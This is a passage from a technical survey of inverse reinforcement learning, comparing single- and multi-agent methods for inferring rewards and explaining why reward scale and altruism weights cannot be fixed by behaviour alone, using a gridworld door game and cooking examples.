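Cascaded IRL doesn't restrict the classifier's scores, and works out the reward afterwards. A year earlier, Klein, Geist and colleagues had tied the scores to the reward from the start in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification*. They assume, as in the door game, that the reward is a weighted sum of features. The action value is then a sum, with the same weights, of *feature expectations*, which are the expected discounted counts of each feature after the agent takes a given action and then follows its usual policy. The classifier must compute its scores as weighted sums of these expectations, so the weights it learns are also the weights of the reward function.

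Suppose a corridor agent always goes right after its first move, and the pellet is the only feature. Going right first gives a feature expectation of 1 from cell 2 and 0.9 from cell 1. Going left first from either cell delays the pellet to the third move and gives 0.81. If the pellet's weight is θ, the gap between the scores for right and left is 0.19θ in cell 2 and 0.09θ in cell 1. The classifier can't add 5 to both scores in cell 2, because no value of θ would do that.

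The data don't determine θ, so the method still needs a way to choose it. Klein and colleagues ask for a margin of 1 between the agent's action and the others, and they penalise large weights. In the corridor, with both cells equally common in the data, a penalty strength of 0.1 gives θ = 1.4, and halving the penalty doubles θ to 2.8. Their guarantee concerns how close the observed policy is to optimal under the inferred reward. They note that scale doesn't affect this guarantee, so one could just as well set the length of the weight vector to 1.

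The difficult part is estimating feature expectations for actions the agent doesn't take. When only the agent's own behaviour is available, Klein and colleagues assume that a wrong action delays the right one by a single move. That is true in cell 1, where going left means bumping into the wall, but not in cell 2, where the agent has to walk back. Their simplest version also adds up features along a whole trajectory. Senadeera and colleagues list the need for full trajectories as a limitation in the 2024 conference version of *EMOTE*. This limitation seems fairly mild. With γ = 0.9, an event 50 moves away counts for only half a per cent as much as an immediate one, so a long stretch of play would work nearly as well as a finished game.

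The shortcut worked in Klein and colleagues' own test, on a three-lane highway with random traffic. The expert driver's reward favoured speed, penalised leaving the road, and penalised collisions more heavily. After about 100 recorded moves, an agent that optimised the inferred reward drove almost as well as the expert, and as well as an agent trained by an older method that had a full model of the highway. One run with 400 moves was about 100 times faster than 70 rounds of the older method. An ordinary classifier that copied the expert's actions did worse with 400 moves than structured classification did with about ten. Since Klein and colleagues judged the driving by the expert's true reward, multiplying the inferred reward by 100 would not have changed any of these results.

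### Maximum entropy and relative entropy

Maximum entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, looks for the reward under which a softmax-like agent would behave as the observed one does. According to *IQ-Learn* (2021), the classical version alternates between two passes. A backward pass through the game computes the values of states and the probabilities of actions under the current guess at the reward. A forward pass then shows how the guess should change. Each round therefore requires solving the game for a new reward function. This is trivial in a corridor, but in the door game it requires a model of the environment that includes the learner, whose policy changes throughout training.

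This method computes every state's value from the same reward function, so the level of the scores cannot shift arbitrarily from cell to cell, as it can in the cascaded method. The scale comes from the usual choice of β = 1, which is left unstated.

Relative entropy IRL, published by Boularias, Kober and Peters in 2011, avoids solving the game by comparing the agent with a second policy, often a random one. It finds trajectory probabilities that match the features of the observed behaviour while staying as close as possible to those of the comparison policy. A higher total reward makes a trajectory more likely relative to its probability under the comparison policy. Setting β = 1 again defines the unit, but the reward now measures departures from the comparison policy. If that policy already tends to eat pellets, a smaller reward for pellets is enough to explain why the agent eats them.

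Klein and colleagues note that the method needs trajectories from a policy other than the expert's. Senadeera and colleagues prepared a set of random trajectories in advance for their experiments with *EMOTE*. This is easy in a simulation, but the learner in the door game can't ask the yellow agent to move at random for a few hundred steps, and a robot can't ask a person to do that either.

| Method | Needs, besides the agent's own moves | What sets the scale |
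|---|---|---|
| Cascaded supervised IRL | Nothing, with some heuristics | When training stops, or the chosen margin |
| Structured classification | Feature expectations, usually from full trajectories | The margin and the penalty on large weights |
| Relative entropy IRL | Trajectories from a comparison policy | β = 1, relative to that policy |
| Maximum entropy IRL | A model of the game, to solve again for each new guess | β = 1 |

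The cascaded method has the fewest requirements for a learner that must act while watching another agent play, which is presumably why Senadeera and colleagues chose it. *EMOTE* keeps the method's second stage and replaces the classifier. Of the four methods, the cascaded method also produces the least constrained scores.

### Setting the level of the scores

Newer versions of the classify-then-regress approach deal with the arbitrary levels explicitly. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, work with robots whose actions are continuous, such as how far to move an arm. They first train a diffusion policy, a model that gradually refines random noise into plausible expert actions. The model nudges each action in the direction in which Q rises. This determines how Q varies between actions in the same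 state, but a different constant could still be added to Q in each state, as in the corridor. A second network estimates these constants. It sets Q to zero once an episode has ended and is otherwise trained to keep the implied rewards small from one state to the next. The reward then follows from the rearranged equation that Klein and colleagues used.

Van der Laan and colleagues ask the designer to supply the missing information by stating, for every state, the average reward over some reference choice of actions. The reference choice is often a single action with a known reward, such as doing nothing. Earlier work by Geng and colleagues required such an action. The method then needs one classifier, to estimate the agent's policy, and a series of ordinary regressions.

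Both ideas are easy to try on the softmax agent from the corridor, whose choices show gaps of 1.8 in cell 1 and 3.8 in cell 2. If going left is known to cost 1 point, the score b for going left from cell 1 has to satisfy b = −1 + 0.9(b + 1.8), which gives 6.2. Going left from cell 2 leads to the same place at the same cost, so its score is also 6.2, and the true rewards follow. Other ways of setting the levels do less well:

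| Rule for setting the levels | Pellet | Step from cell 1 to cell 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 0 for going left | 3.8 | −1.62 |
| Smallest squared rewards, each possible move counted once | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| Going left costs 1 | 10 | −1 |
| Going left costs nothing | 20 | 0 |

All four rows predict the same probability for each choice. The smallest-rewards rule, a simplified version of Chen and colleagues' rule, gets the signs right but makes a step look three times as important as a pellet. Assuming that a move to the left has a reward of zero, when its true reward is −1, doubles the estimated value of the pellet. Using a reference action with a known reward is clearly the best of these options, but it requires knowing that reward, and the learner in the door game has no independent source for how many points the yellow agent loses on a wasted step.

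The published tests suggest that setting the levels is worth the effort. When Chen and colleagues left out the network that supplies the missing numbers, performance fell on all their tasks, which included mazes and simulated robot manipulation. Van der Laan and colleagues compared their method with that of Geng and colleagues in a simulation where the true reward was known. With 40 actions to choose from, the new method's mean squared error stayed below 0.5, while the older method's rose above 4 because the reference action appeared too rarely in the data.

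They also tried adding a second dataset that recorded outcomes but not actions. With 20 actions and 5,000 extra trajectories, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 when the method used only a reference action. So a few honest reports of how well things are going for the other agent could be quite valuable, even if they don't say what it did.

### Scale in the newer methods

None of this determines the scale, and van der Laan and colleagues acknowledge that interpreting the size of a reward requires a unit from elsewhere. Chen and colleagues standardise the rewards during training, using the rewards' running mean and standard deviation.

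They then judge the result by its correlation with the true reward, which averages 0.77 over six tasks. This is the highest of the nine methods they compare, but the correlation would be the same if every inferred reward were ten times too large. It also depends on whether one compares rewards for single moves or whole episodes. *IQ-Learn*, which learns Q directly and skips the backward pass of maximum entropy IRL, reached 0.99 on a simulated hopping robot after ten demonstrations, but averaged only 0.53 in Chen and colleagues' tests. The tasks differed, but the 0.99 is also for total rewards over episodes, in which errors from potential shaping largely cancel out, while the 0.53 is for single moves. The single-move correlation is more relevant to a learner that adds the inferred reward to its own at every step, through a handful of event weights.

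In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer and colleagues (2025) train a model to predict rewards from the behaviour of agents that make mistakes, without assuming that the agents follow a softmax or any other rule. They show that with enough data and under mild assumptions, the model's predictions become as good as the available information allows. On simulated robot tasks, it worked with many kinds of poor demonstration. This method needs examples of behaviour for which the reward is already known, and those examples would also supply the unit. For the yellow agent, we would need examples from similar agents whose rewards somebody could measure, which brings back the requirement that IRL was meant to remove.

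Chen and colleagues' method and van der Laan and colleagues' method both use a stored batch of data. A learner could rerun either one as its record grows. Van der Laan and colleagues' method would be easier to adapt, because each of its parts is a standard tool that can take in new data. Until someone does this in a shared environment, the online version that Senadeera and colleagues built in 2022 is closer to what the door game requires, despite its arbitrary levels.

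## Estimating rewards when agents respond to and care about one another

Suppose the yellow agent starts watching the learner, notices that the learner sometimes opens the door when somebody is standing beside it, and goes to stand there. On the last turn before the learner leaves for another part of the grid, staying beside the door gives a 50% chance that the learner opens it, and stepping away gives no chance. If an open door is worth 10 to the yellow agent and a closed door is worth 0, then with γ = 0.9 staying is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5 more than stepping away.

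Single-agent IRL treats the learner's moves as part of the environment. If its model has the door opening at random, wherever the yellow agent stands, then standing on that square achieves nothing, and the method attributes the whole 4.5 to the agent liking the square. A learner that believed this would keep the door shut and leave the agent where it is. A model in which the door opens more often when the agent is near would avoid this mistake, but only until the learner changed its own behaviour.

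*Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lin, Adams and Beling, 2018) uses share trading to show when the shortcut is safe. In a market with many traders, their actions largely cancel out, so each trader can reasonably treat the rest as a random process. If a few traders dominate, each has to think about how the others will respond. The door game, with two agents on a small grid, is much closer to the market dominated by a few traders.

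Multi-agent IRL estimates a reward function for each agent to explain their joint behaviour. This requires an assumption about how the agents take account of one another, and methods differ mainly in that assumption.

### Assuming an equilibrium

Researchers have traditionally assumed that the players have reached an equilibrium. Lin and colleagues study five kinds of equilibrium in two-player games. They assume that the observer knows both players' policies. They also assume that the observer knows which kind of equilibrium the players follow, because it can't be inferred from the actions alone.

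Each kind of equilibrium translates into a set of linear inequalities that the rewards must satisfy. The choice matters a great deal, as the stag hunt shows. An observer who sees both players hunt the stag would conclude the following:

| Assumed kind of play | What the observer concludes |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Neither player would gain by switching to hare while the other hunts the stag |
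| Coordination equilibrium | The same, and no other outcome is better for either player |
| Adversarial equilibrium | The same as for Nash, and hunting the stag alone is at least as good as hunting it together |
| Cooperation for the highest total | The two rewards add up to most when both hunt the stag |

If we assume that stag hunters are in a coordination equilibrium, their behaviour implies that each does at least as well with company as without, whereas assuming an adversarial equilibrium implies the reverse from the same behaviour. Lin and colleagues suggest that two power suppliers competing in a local market might play an adversarial equilibrium, and that a basketball team might play for the highest total reward. The other two kinds of equilibrium they consider are the Nash equilibrium and the correlated equilibrium that each give the highest total reward of their kind. In a correlated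 equilibrium, the players can coordinate through a shared signal, as drivers do at traffic lights.

Three of the five kinds therefore refer to the sum of the players' rewards, which makes sense only if a unit of reward is the same size for both players. The observer has assumed a common scale before inferring anything. When the players cooperate to get the highest total, the inequalities constrain only that total, so the players' behaviour gives no information about how the total is divided between them.

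Many rewards satisfy the inequalities. For cooperation, coordination and adversarial play, Lin and colleagues put a Gaussian prior on the rewards and choose the most probable ones that satisfy the inequalities. All-zero rewards always do, so a prior centred on zero would give an estimate of zero. The observer therefore has to choose a different centre, and doubling that centre doubles the estimated rewards.

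A linear programme estimates the rewards for the two highest-total equilibria. It favours large rewards and those under which the observed play comes close to the best total that the players could achieve by cooperating fully. Favouring large rewards rules out the all-zero reward but doesn't determine the true size. Any positive multiple of a solution also satisfies the inequalities, so a largest solution exists only within limits that the designer has set.

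### Teammates who don't know each other's goals

People who have just met are unlikely to play an equilibrium. In *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023) model teammates who begin with little idea of each other's goals and adapt as they go. Their method, MIRL-ToM, has three steps.

1. Write down a few reward profiles that a teammate might have, such as caring only about the task or only about helping.
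2. Go through the recorded moves and update the probability of each profile by Bayes' rule. A profile gains probability when it makes the observed move more likely than the other profiles do.
3. For each agent separately, run maximum entropy IRL, simulating its teammate according to the probabilities at that point in the game.

If a helpful teammate steps towards a call for help 80% of the time and an unhelpful one does so 20% of the time, then seeing two steps towards the caller raises the probability that the teammate is helpful from 50% to 94%.

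The test game is a search-and-rescue task with two simulated agents, a Medic and an Explorer. Both search a grid for victims, the Medic treats the victims, and the two agents must be in the same place to evacuate anyone. Wu and colleagues recorded 16 games of 25 steps and compared the inferred rewards with the ones they had written.

The inferred rewards reproduced the behaviour well. Even when the method had the Explorer's true reward to work with, a Medic acting on its inferred reward carried out 2.81 evacuations per game, against 2.94 in a simulation with the true reward. The weights were much less accurate:

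| Medic's weight on | True | Inferred, with the Explorer's true reward | Inferred, with three rough profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuating | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Treating victims | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Searching | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Waiting | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The Medic waits for about nine steps of each game, partly because it can't evacuate anyone until the Explorer arrives. The estimated weight on waiting seems to partly reflect this constraint rather than a preference. This matters little for predicting the Medic, but a learner that added these weights to its own reward would value letting the Medic wait about as much as helping it evacuate a victim. The weights in each column of the full list add up to about 1, so the comparison concerns only their relative sizes.

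The choice of profiles was crucial. When each agent believed that its teammate wanted the opposite of what it really wanted, the weights never settled. The three rough profiles in the last column were random behaviour, task goals only and social goals only. None was the true reward, but they produced behaviour about as close to the original as the true reward did. Wu and colleagues also recorded agents that were unsure of each other's goals and updated their beliefs during play, and again recovered similar behaviour. Somebody still has to draw up the profiles, which is easier for a rescue game than for people in general.

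### Averaging over what the others might do

*Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (Haynam, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) presents MAMQL, a method that doesn't require a list of profiles. MAMQL trains a critic for each agent, a network that estimates the value of the agent's action averaged over what the other agents are likely to do. If a partner hunts the stag 80% of the time, and hunting it is worth 2 together and 0 alone, the critic should value hunting the stag at 1.6. Each agent's policy is a softmax of its own critic's values.

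This still assumes a quantal response equilibrium, but nobody has to solve for it in advance. Training repeats three steps:

1. Let the current policies play the game, and store their moves.
2. Adjust each critic by the rule from *IQ-Learn*, which raises the rewards implied by the experts' moves while holding down the values of the states that the current policies visit.
3. Fit a reward function for each agent whose average over the other agents' actions matches the reward that its critic implies.

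Step 3 does not determine the rewards uniquely, because many rewards have the same average. Hunting the stag also averages 1.6 if it is worth 1.5 together and 2 alone, which would be a very different game. In step 2, Haynam and colleagues use only the state that actually followed each move, a shortcut taken from the cascaded method. They acknowledge that this introduces bias but argue that it should be acceptable once the learned policies are good enough to make the recorded moves likely.

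They tested MAMQL on three games. In Gems, two agents collect gems of their own colour for 1 point each, or purple gems worth six times as much, which they can collect only if both are standing on purple gems at the same moment. In Overcooked, two cooks make soup, and both receive 10 points when either delivers one. In the driving game, four cars cross a junction, and each gets 2 points for reaching its destination and loses 4 for a collision. The table gives the average scores of agents trained from recorded play, per agent in Gems and for the whole group in the other games:

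| | Gems | Overcooked | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The experts themselves | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |
| IQ-Learn with a critic that takes in everyone's actions | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| IQ-Learn for each agent separately | 8.65 | 0 | −1.14 |

The last row is good evidence against treating other agents as part of the environment. A method that works well for single agents never produced a soup when applied to each cook separately. MAMQL did much better, though it scored only a little over half as much as the experts in Overcooked.

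Haynam and colleagues also report that MAMQL's rewards were 3 to 300 times closer to the true ones, by mean squared error, than those of the other multi-agent methods. Unlike the correlations Chen and colleagues report, this measure penalises rewards of the wrong size. But β is an input to the method, and the experts were simulated agents, so the result doesn't show that the method could find the scale of a person's rewards. MAMQL also needs thousands of practice games in which it controls every player, which is possible in a simulator but not with a real partner.

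### Agents that are still learning

All these methods assume that the observed agents already know how to play. Suppose an agent takes the better of two actions 50% of the time at the start of the record and 98% of the time by the end. If the learner pools equal numbers of early and late moves, the combined rate is 74%. With β = 1, the late moves alone imply a difference of about 3.9 between the actions' values, but the pooled moves imply only about 1.0, because the learner treats the agent's early mistakes as evidence that it cares little which action it takes.

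Discarding the early moves would help if the learner knew when the agent had stopped improving. The improvement is also evidence, since it shows what training rewarded, but using it requires a model of how the agent learns. Wu and colleagues' unsure teammates come closest to this case, but they learn about each other rather than how to play. Villin and Dimitrakakis list learning from agents that are still learning among the extensions they would like to see.

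### A model of agents that care about others

So far the agents have responded to one another only to get more for themselves. Villin and Dimitrakakis separate what an agent wants for itself, its *intrinsic reward* r, from what it wants for others. The effective reward that drives agent i's behaviour is

Rᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢ × (the average of the other agents' intrinsic rewards)

The altruism level λ is 0 for a selfish agent and 1 for one that gives the others' average reward as much weight as its own. At −1, the agent values a loss to the others as much as an equal gain to itself. If all the agents have λ = −1, their effective rewards sum to zero, so the game is zero-sum. If two agents both have λ = 1, they share the same effective reward and the game is fully cooperative. Mixed-motive games lie in between.

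The composite reward from the door game has the same form. Dividing w R + (1 − w) k R̂ by w doesn't change the learner's best policy, and it leaves R + λR̂ with

λ = (1 − w)k / w

A learner with w = 0.5 and k = 10 therefore behaves like an agent with an altruism level of 10 towards the reward it inferred. This could be extremely selfless or only fair, depending on the units of R̂.

The model makes some strong assumptions. Agents know each other's intrinsic rewards, which is plausible for people who have worked together for years, but Wu and colleagues wanted to avoid this assumption. Each agent applies the same λ to everyone it meets. An agent's intrinsic reward depends only on the state and its own action, although the state can include the effects of what others have done.

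### Why one group isn't enough

Cook A often hands an onion to cook B. From A's choices, with β = 1, an observer works out that handing it over is worth 3 points more to A than keeping it. Several explanations fit, and they make different predictions about what A will do when working with cook C, who has no use for onions:

| Value to A of the act itself | A's λ | Value of the onion to B | A's total with B | A's total with C |
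|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | anything | 3 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

If the total with C is 1, handing over an onion is worth 1 to A in itself, and B's benefit accounts for the other 2. To find λ, the observer also needs to know how much the onion is worth to B, which they should be able to infer from B's own behaviour. If it is worth 4 to B, A's λ is 2/4 = 0.5.

In a longer game, the observer must also separate immediate rewards from future ones. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that observing one group determines the agents' intrinsic rewards only up to potential shaping, even if the observer already knows every λ. Observing an agent with a new partner helps in the same way as observing it in a new environment, because the partner's policy is part of the dynamics the agent faces. Rolland and colleagues' test for new environments also applies to new partners, and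 it still requires a matrix of rank 2|S| − 1. Roughly, the partners must behave differently enough to change what an agent's actions lead to.

Observing A with two partners is enough if A is selfish. If A cares about its partners, errors in the estimates of their rewards can offset an error in the estimate of A's, so the observer has to determine their rewards as well. The main theorem is that if the observer sees every agent in two groups, and each pair of groups meets the rank condition, the behaviour determines every λ exactly and every intrinsic reward up to a constant. With three cooks who work two at a time, the shifts AB, BC and AC are enough. For larger groups, three groups are enough if there is one spare agent and the rank condition holds.

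The proof asks what could disguise a wrong λ. Suppose the observer puts A's at 0.25 instead of 0.5.

- A's long-run values can't make up the difference, because the rank condition allows them to shift only by a constant.
- A's intrinsic reward can't do it either, because A would need one correction when working with B and another when working with C.
- Doubling the intrinsic rewards of B and C would restore A's behaviour, but then B and C would choose differently themselves.

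### Inferring the policies first

The rank condition is hard to check when agents make mistakes and β is unknown, and an observer can rarely choose which agents work together. Villin and Dimitrakakis therefore use whatever groups are available and compute a probability distribution over rewards and altruism levels.

The direct way to estimate the rewards is to propose a set of rewards and λs, compute the quantal response equilibrium for each group, and calculate how likely the recorded moves are under it. This requires solving a game for every proposal. The paper's main method, the policy-oriented reward posterior (PORP), starts with the policies instead.

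1. For each group, draw a sample of policies that fit the recorded moves.
2. Propose an intrinsic reward and a λ for each agent, along with a value of β.
3. Compute each agent's action values on the assumption that everyone sticks to the sampled policies, and turn the values into softmax probabilities.
4. Measure how far each agent's policy is from those probabilities, and take the largest gap. The smaller the gap, the more probable the proposal.

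The gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agents' action probabilities and those the proposal predicts, summed over all states. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. If a cook takes the better of two actions 73% of the time and the proposal predicts 88%, that state adds about 0.08. The probability of a proposal is proportional to its prior probability times exp(−c × gap), where c sets how strictly the observer expects the agents to follow the softmax model.

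PORP relaxes the assumption that agents play a quantal response equilibrium, since the gap is zero only for such an equilibrium. Villin and Dimitrakakis present it as free of that assumption, which is less accurate. PORP is still faster than the direct method, taking 384 seconds rather than about 6,200 on the larger random games described below, according to their preprint.

### Random games

The main test used three-player games with 512 states, five actions and random dynamics. Four agents took turns playing, in four possible groups of three. Each method used 200 recorded runs of 1,000 steps, either all from one group or divided among the four. The errors in the table are mean squared errors, scaled so that random guessing would score 1.

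| Method | Groups observed | Error in λ |
|---|---|---|
| PORP | 4 | 0.024 |
| PORP | 1 | 0.352 |
| Direct method | 4 | 0.040 |
| Direct method | 1 | 0.059 |
| MAMQL | 1 | 0.855 |
| MAAIRL, an older adversarial method | 1 | 3.313 |

PORP's error was 0.024, against 0.855 for MAMQL, and MAAIRL did worse than guessing. The comparison isn't quite fair, because MAMQL and MAAIRL can't combine groups and so used only one. They did have the true value of β, though, and Villin and Dimitrakakis adapted both to the altruism model. With one group, PORP's error is 0.352, which is still lower than MAMQL's, and the rest of its advantage comes from the extra groups.

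The direct method's 0.059 with a single group is surprising, because the theorem implies that one group shouldn't be enough. The priors and the limits on the rewards probably supplied some of the missing information. In four-player games, though, the direct method got worse as the amount of data grew. PORP benefited from extra groups in those games too, but when the number of runs is fixed, each added group leaves fewer runs for the others.

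In the preprint's robustness tests, the estimates of intrinsic reward became no better than guesses when Villin and Dimitrakakis made the prior on rewards almost flat. Both methods also performed poorly when the agents behaved almost randomly or almost without error. The theorem assumes that the observer knows the policies perfectly. With finite data, the prior can still strongly affect the estimates.

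### Spiteful cooks and a kind partner

The other test is a simplified version of Overcooked with three cooks, two of whom work each shift. One cook gets a point for delivering soup, another for cooking it, and the third for either. The cooks are also slightly spiteful, with λ between −0.25 and 0, and can get in each other's way, for instance by blocking the pot. Each method had 1,000 recorded runs.

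| Method | Groups observed | Error in λ | Error in intrinsic rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| PORP | 3 | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| PORP | 1 | 0.076 | 0.225 |
| MAMQL | 1 | 0.080 | 0.330 |

With data from only one group, PORP was hardly better than MAMQL at estimating altruism. Almost all of its tenfold advantage came from having data on the cooks in different pairs, as the theorem would lead us to expect.

Villin and Dimitrakakis then replaced one cook with an artificial partner. The partner maximised the inferred intrinsic reward of the cook it replaced plus λ times that of the remaining cook, with λ ranging from −8 to 8. The remaining cook pursued only its own true reward. With PORP's estimates from three groups, the partner behaved almost exactly like one that knew the true rewards, and the cook did better as λ rose. With MAMQL's estimates, raising λ didn't help the cook and sometimes hurt it.

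For example, suppose a spiteful cook stands in front of the pot to spoil a colleague's soup, and the method wrongly infers that the cook likes that spot. A partner built to be kind will then help the cook stand there, and the kinder its designer makes it, the more it will sacrifice to do so. A learner with a small own-reward weight w runs the same risk in the door game.

### Where the scale enters

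The last step of the proof rules out doubling B's rewards because B would make fewer mistakes with twice as much at stake. But that follows only if B's β stays the same. Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that all agents share one β, which they describe as a simplification, and for two agents only this assumption fixes λ.

To see why, let the agents have their own rationality parameters β₁ and β₂, and pick any two positive numbers a and b. Now make these changes:

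- multiply r₁ by a and r₂ by b
- divide β₁ by a and β₂ by b
- multiply λ₁ by a/b and λ₂ by b/a

Agent 1's effective reward becomes

a r₁ + (a/b) λ₁ × b r₂ = a (r₁ + λ₁ r₂)

which is a times what it was. Dividing β₁ by a cancels this, as it does for a single agent, so agent 1's choice probabilities don't change. The same calculation with b works for agent 2. It holds in every state of every game the two might play together, so watching them for longer doesn't help.

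In the kitchen, the observer knows that B's benefit adds 2 points to the value of handing over an onion. Three ways of getting there fit the behaviour of both cooks:

| B's β | Value of the onion to B | A's λ | B's benefit as it counts for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.25 | 2 |

So A could be wholeheartedly generous towards a careful cook who gains little from an onion, or only mildly generous towards a careless one who gains a lot. If B is twice as careful as A but the observer assumes they are equally careful, the observer will estimate B's rewards to be twice as large as they should be. A will then look half as altruistic as it is, and B will look twice as altruistic as it is.

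With three cooks, the model can determine λ even if each cook has a different β, as long as at least two of them care about others. If A, B and C have scale factors a, b and c, A's altruism has to change by a factor of a/b towards B and a/c towards C. But A has only one λ in the model, so b must equal c unless A is selfish. Likewise, a must equal c unless B is selfish. If neither is selfish, all three factors are equal and cancel out of every λ.

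That replaces one assumption about scale with another. If A gives up more for B than for C, an observer who assumes that A cares equally about everybody will conclude that B has more to gain. If A actually likes B better, the observer will wrongly conclude that B's points are bigger. Real people differ both in how carefully they choose and in whom they care about, and if we drop both assumptions, behaviour no longer determines λ.

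The experiments couldn't have exposed this problem. All the agents in each test had the same β, and their intrinsic rewards ran from 0 to 1, a range that Villin and Dimitrakakis also imposed on the estimates.

Unlike an outside observer, the learner in the door game knows its own rewards in its own units. If the yellow agent cared about the learner, it might give up a pellet only when this saved the learner more than 5 points. The pellet would then be worth 5λ of the learner's points, which is 5 if the agent values the learner's points as highly as its own (λ = 1) and 1 if λ = 0.2. The learner would know this rate of exchange but would still have to assume a λ to convert the pellet's value into its own points. The actual yellow agent has λ = 0 and never makes such a trade, so the learner can't get even the rate of exchange from watching it.

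## When two rewards need a common scale

A learner doesn't always need to know how many of its own points another agent's pellet is worth. A car predicting whether a pedestrian will step into the road can use an inferred reward in any unit, because the prediction depends only on the product of β and the pedestrian's action values. The penalty for hitting somebody is already part of the car's own reward.

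An assistant with no costs of its own doesn't need a scale either. With w = 0, the composite reward is k times the inferred one, and the best policy is the same for every positive k. Work by Franzmeyer and coauthors comes close to this case. As Senadeera and colleagues describe it, a helper opens doors to give another agent more options.

This exemption is narrow, though. An assistant with two users, such as Ana and Ben, has to compare their rewards. Even with one user, it needs a common scale if it is unsure what that user wants. Suppose it gives equal probability to two reward functions, one in which tea is worth 10 and coffee 0, and another in which tea is worth 0 and coffee 1. An assistant that maximises the average reward will always bring tea, even if the 10 and the 1 differ only because the two functions use different units.

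Scale also doesn't matter if all the agents share one reward. In cooperative IRL, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, the robot and the human have the same reward function by definition, though the robot doesn't know what it is. Doubling that function doesn't change what the robot should do. If the robot's battery use matters, the shared reward has to include it, so the human's preferences determine how it is weighed against everything else.

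In a zero-sum game, the definition of the game fixes the scale. Powers, Smyrnakis and Tembine (2017), in *Empathy in Bimatrix Games*, use the example of matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. The second player's reward is −R, so the first player's composite reward is

w R − (1 − w) R = (2w − 1) R

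With w = 0.75 the first player should play exactly like a selfish player, with w = 0.5 it is indifferent to the result, and with w below 0.5 it should try to lose. But the scale comes entirely from the assumption that the game is zero-sum. If a penny mattered ten times as much to the second player, both would still choose heads half the time at equilibrium, so an observer couldn't tell the difference from their play.

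Scale matters whenever the learner may have to give up some of its own reward to help the other agent. This happens in mixed-motive games, including the door game, where helping lowers the learner's reward.

### The cost of opening the door

Opening the door loses the learner 1 point. Suppose the learner estimates that an open door is worth 10 to the yellow agent. Ignoring any detour, the composite reward for opening it is

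−w + 10(1 − w)k

and leaving it closed brings 0. With w = 0.5 and k = 1, opening the door is worth −0.5 + 5 = 4.5, so the learner opens it. With k = 0.05, it is worth −0.5 + 0.25 = −0.25, and the door stays shut.

The right value of k depends on the learner's estimates. If the learner had trained its classifier for longer and estimated the door's value at 200, k = 0.05 would give 4.5 and be the sensible choice.

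The door game also leaves a fairly wide margin for error in k. With an estimate of 10 and equal weights, the learner opens the door for any k above 0.1, so if the correct value is 1, it can underestimate k by a factor of almost ten without changing its decision. If opening the door lost it 8 points, k would have to be above 0.8, and underestimating it by a quarter would keep the door shut. A rough scale is therefore good enough when the learner loses little by helping and the benefit is large, but not when the loss and the benefit are close.

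### Scale and weight are one quantity

Dividing the composite reward w R + (1 − w) k R̂ by w + (1 − w)k leaves the best policy unchanged and makes the coefficients of R and R̂ add up to 1. The coefficient of R is then

w′ = w / (w + (1 − w)k)

A learner with weight w and scale k therefore has the same best policy as one with weight w′ and a scale of 1. For w = 0.5, this gives:

| k | Composite reward for opening the door | Equivalent weight w′ with a scale of 1 |
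|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.25 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 49.5 | 0.09 |

All four learners give "equal weight" to the two agents, but one is almost completely selfish and another is almost completely selfless. "Equal weight" means nothing until somebody fixes k. Peysakhovich and Lerer's weight of 0.5 for each stag hunter is meaningful because both players' payoffs come from the same table.

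If the learner chooses its actions by a softmax, adjusting β makes up for the division. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in simulation in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*. Multiplying the weights on both agents' rewards by a number led to exactly the same moves as multiplying β by that number.

One could avoid choosing k by trying many values of w and keeping the one that leads to the best behaviour. This works because it amounts to searching for a good w′, but someone has to judge the behaviour, and the chosen w is valid only for that estimate of the reward. If the learner infers the reward again and it comes out three times as large, the same w gives a different trade-off between the two rewards. When Senadeera and colleagues tried several constant weights in a version of Pac-Man, only some led to both a high win rate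 and little harm to the ghost, and they note that the right one is hard to choose in advance.

### Shaping that no longer cancels

Even with the right k, the inferred reward may contain potential shaping. Under a fixed weight the shaping still cancels, but only if the learner adds the whole shaping term on every move. A short list of feature weights usually can't represent that term.

In the earlier example, shaping adds 9 to the yellow agent's reward when the door opens and takes away 1 on every later move. If the feature "the door opens" is active only at the moment of opening, its weight includes the 9, but the deductions go into the weight on steps, so they lower the learner's reward whether or not it opens the door. If the feature instead stays active for as long as the door is open, its weight has to account for both the 9 and the deductions. With 20 moves after the opening, and ignoring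 the other features, these average (9 − 20)/21, or about −0.5 per move.

Senadeera and colleagues used both kinds of feature. In their original layout, the yellow agent is shut away from all its pellets, and the door feature is active only when the door opens. The inferred weight was 10.8. In a second layout, only one of the yellow agent's pellets is behind the door, and the feature stays active while the door is open. The inferred weight was −2.3. They attribute the difference to delay, because the yellow agent may be far from the door when it opens in the second layout. Delay may contribute, but leftover shaping would produce the same pattern of signs. The learner still opened the door in the second layout, though a little less often.

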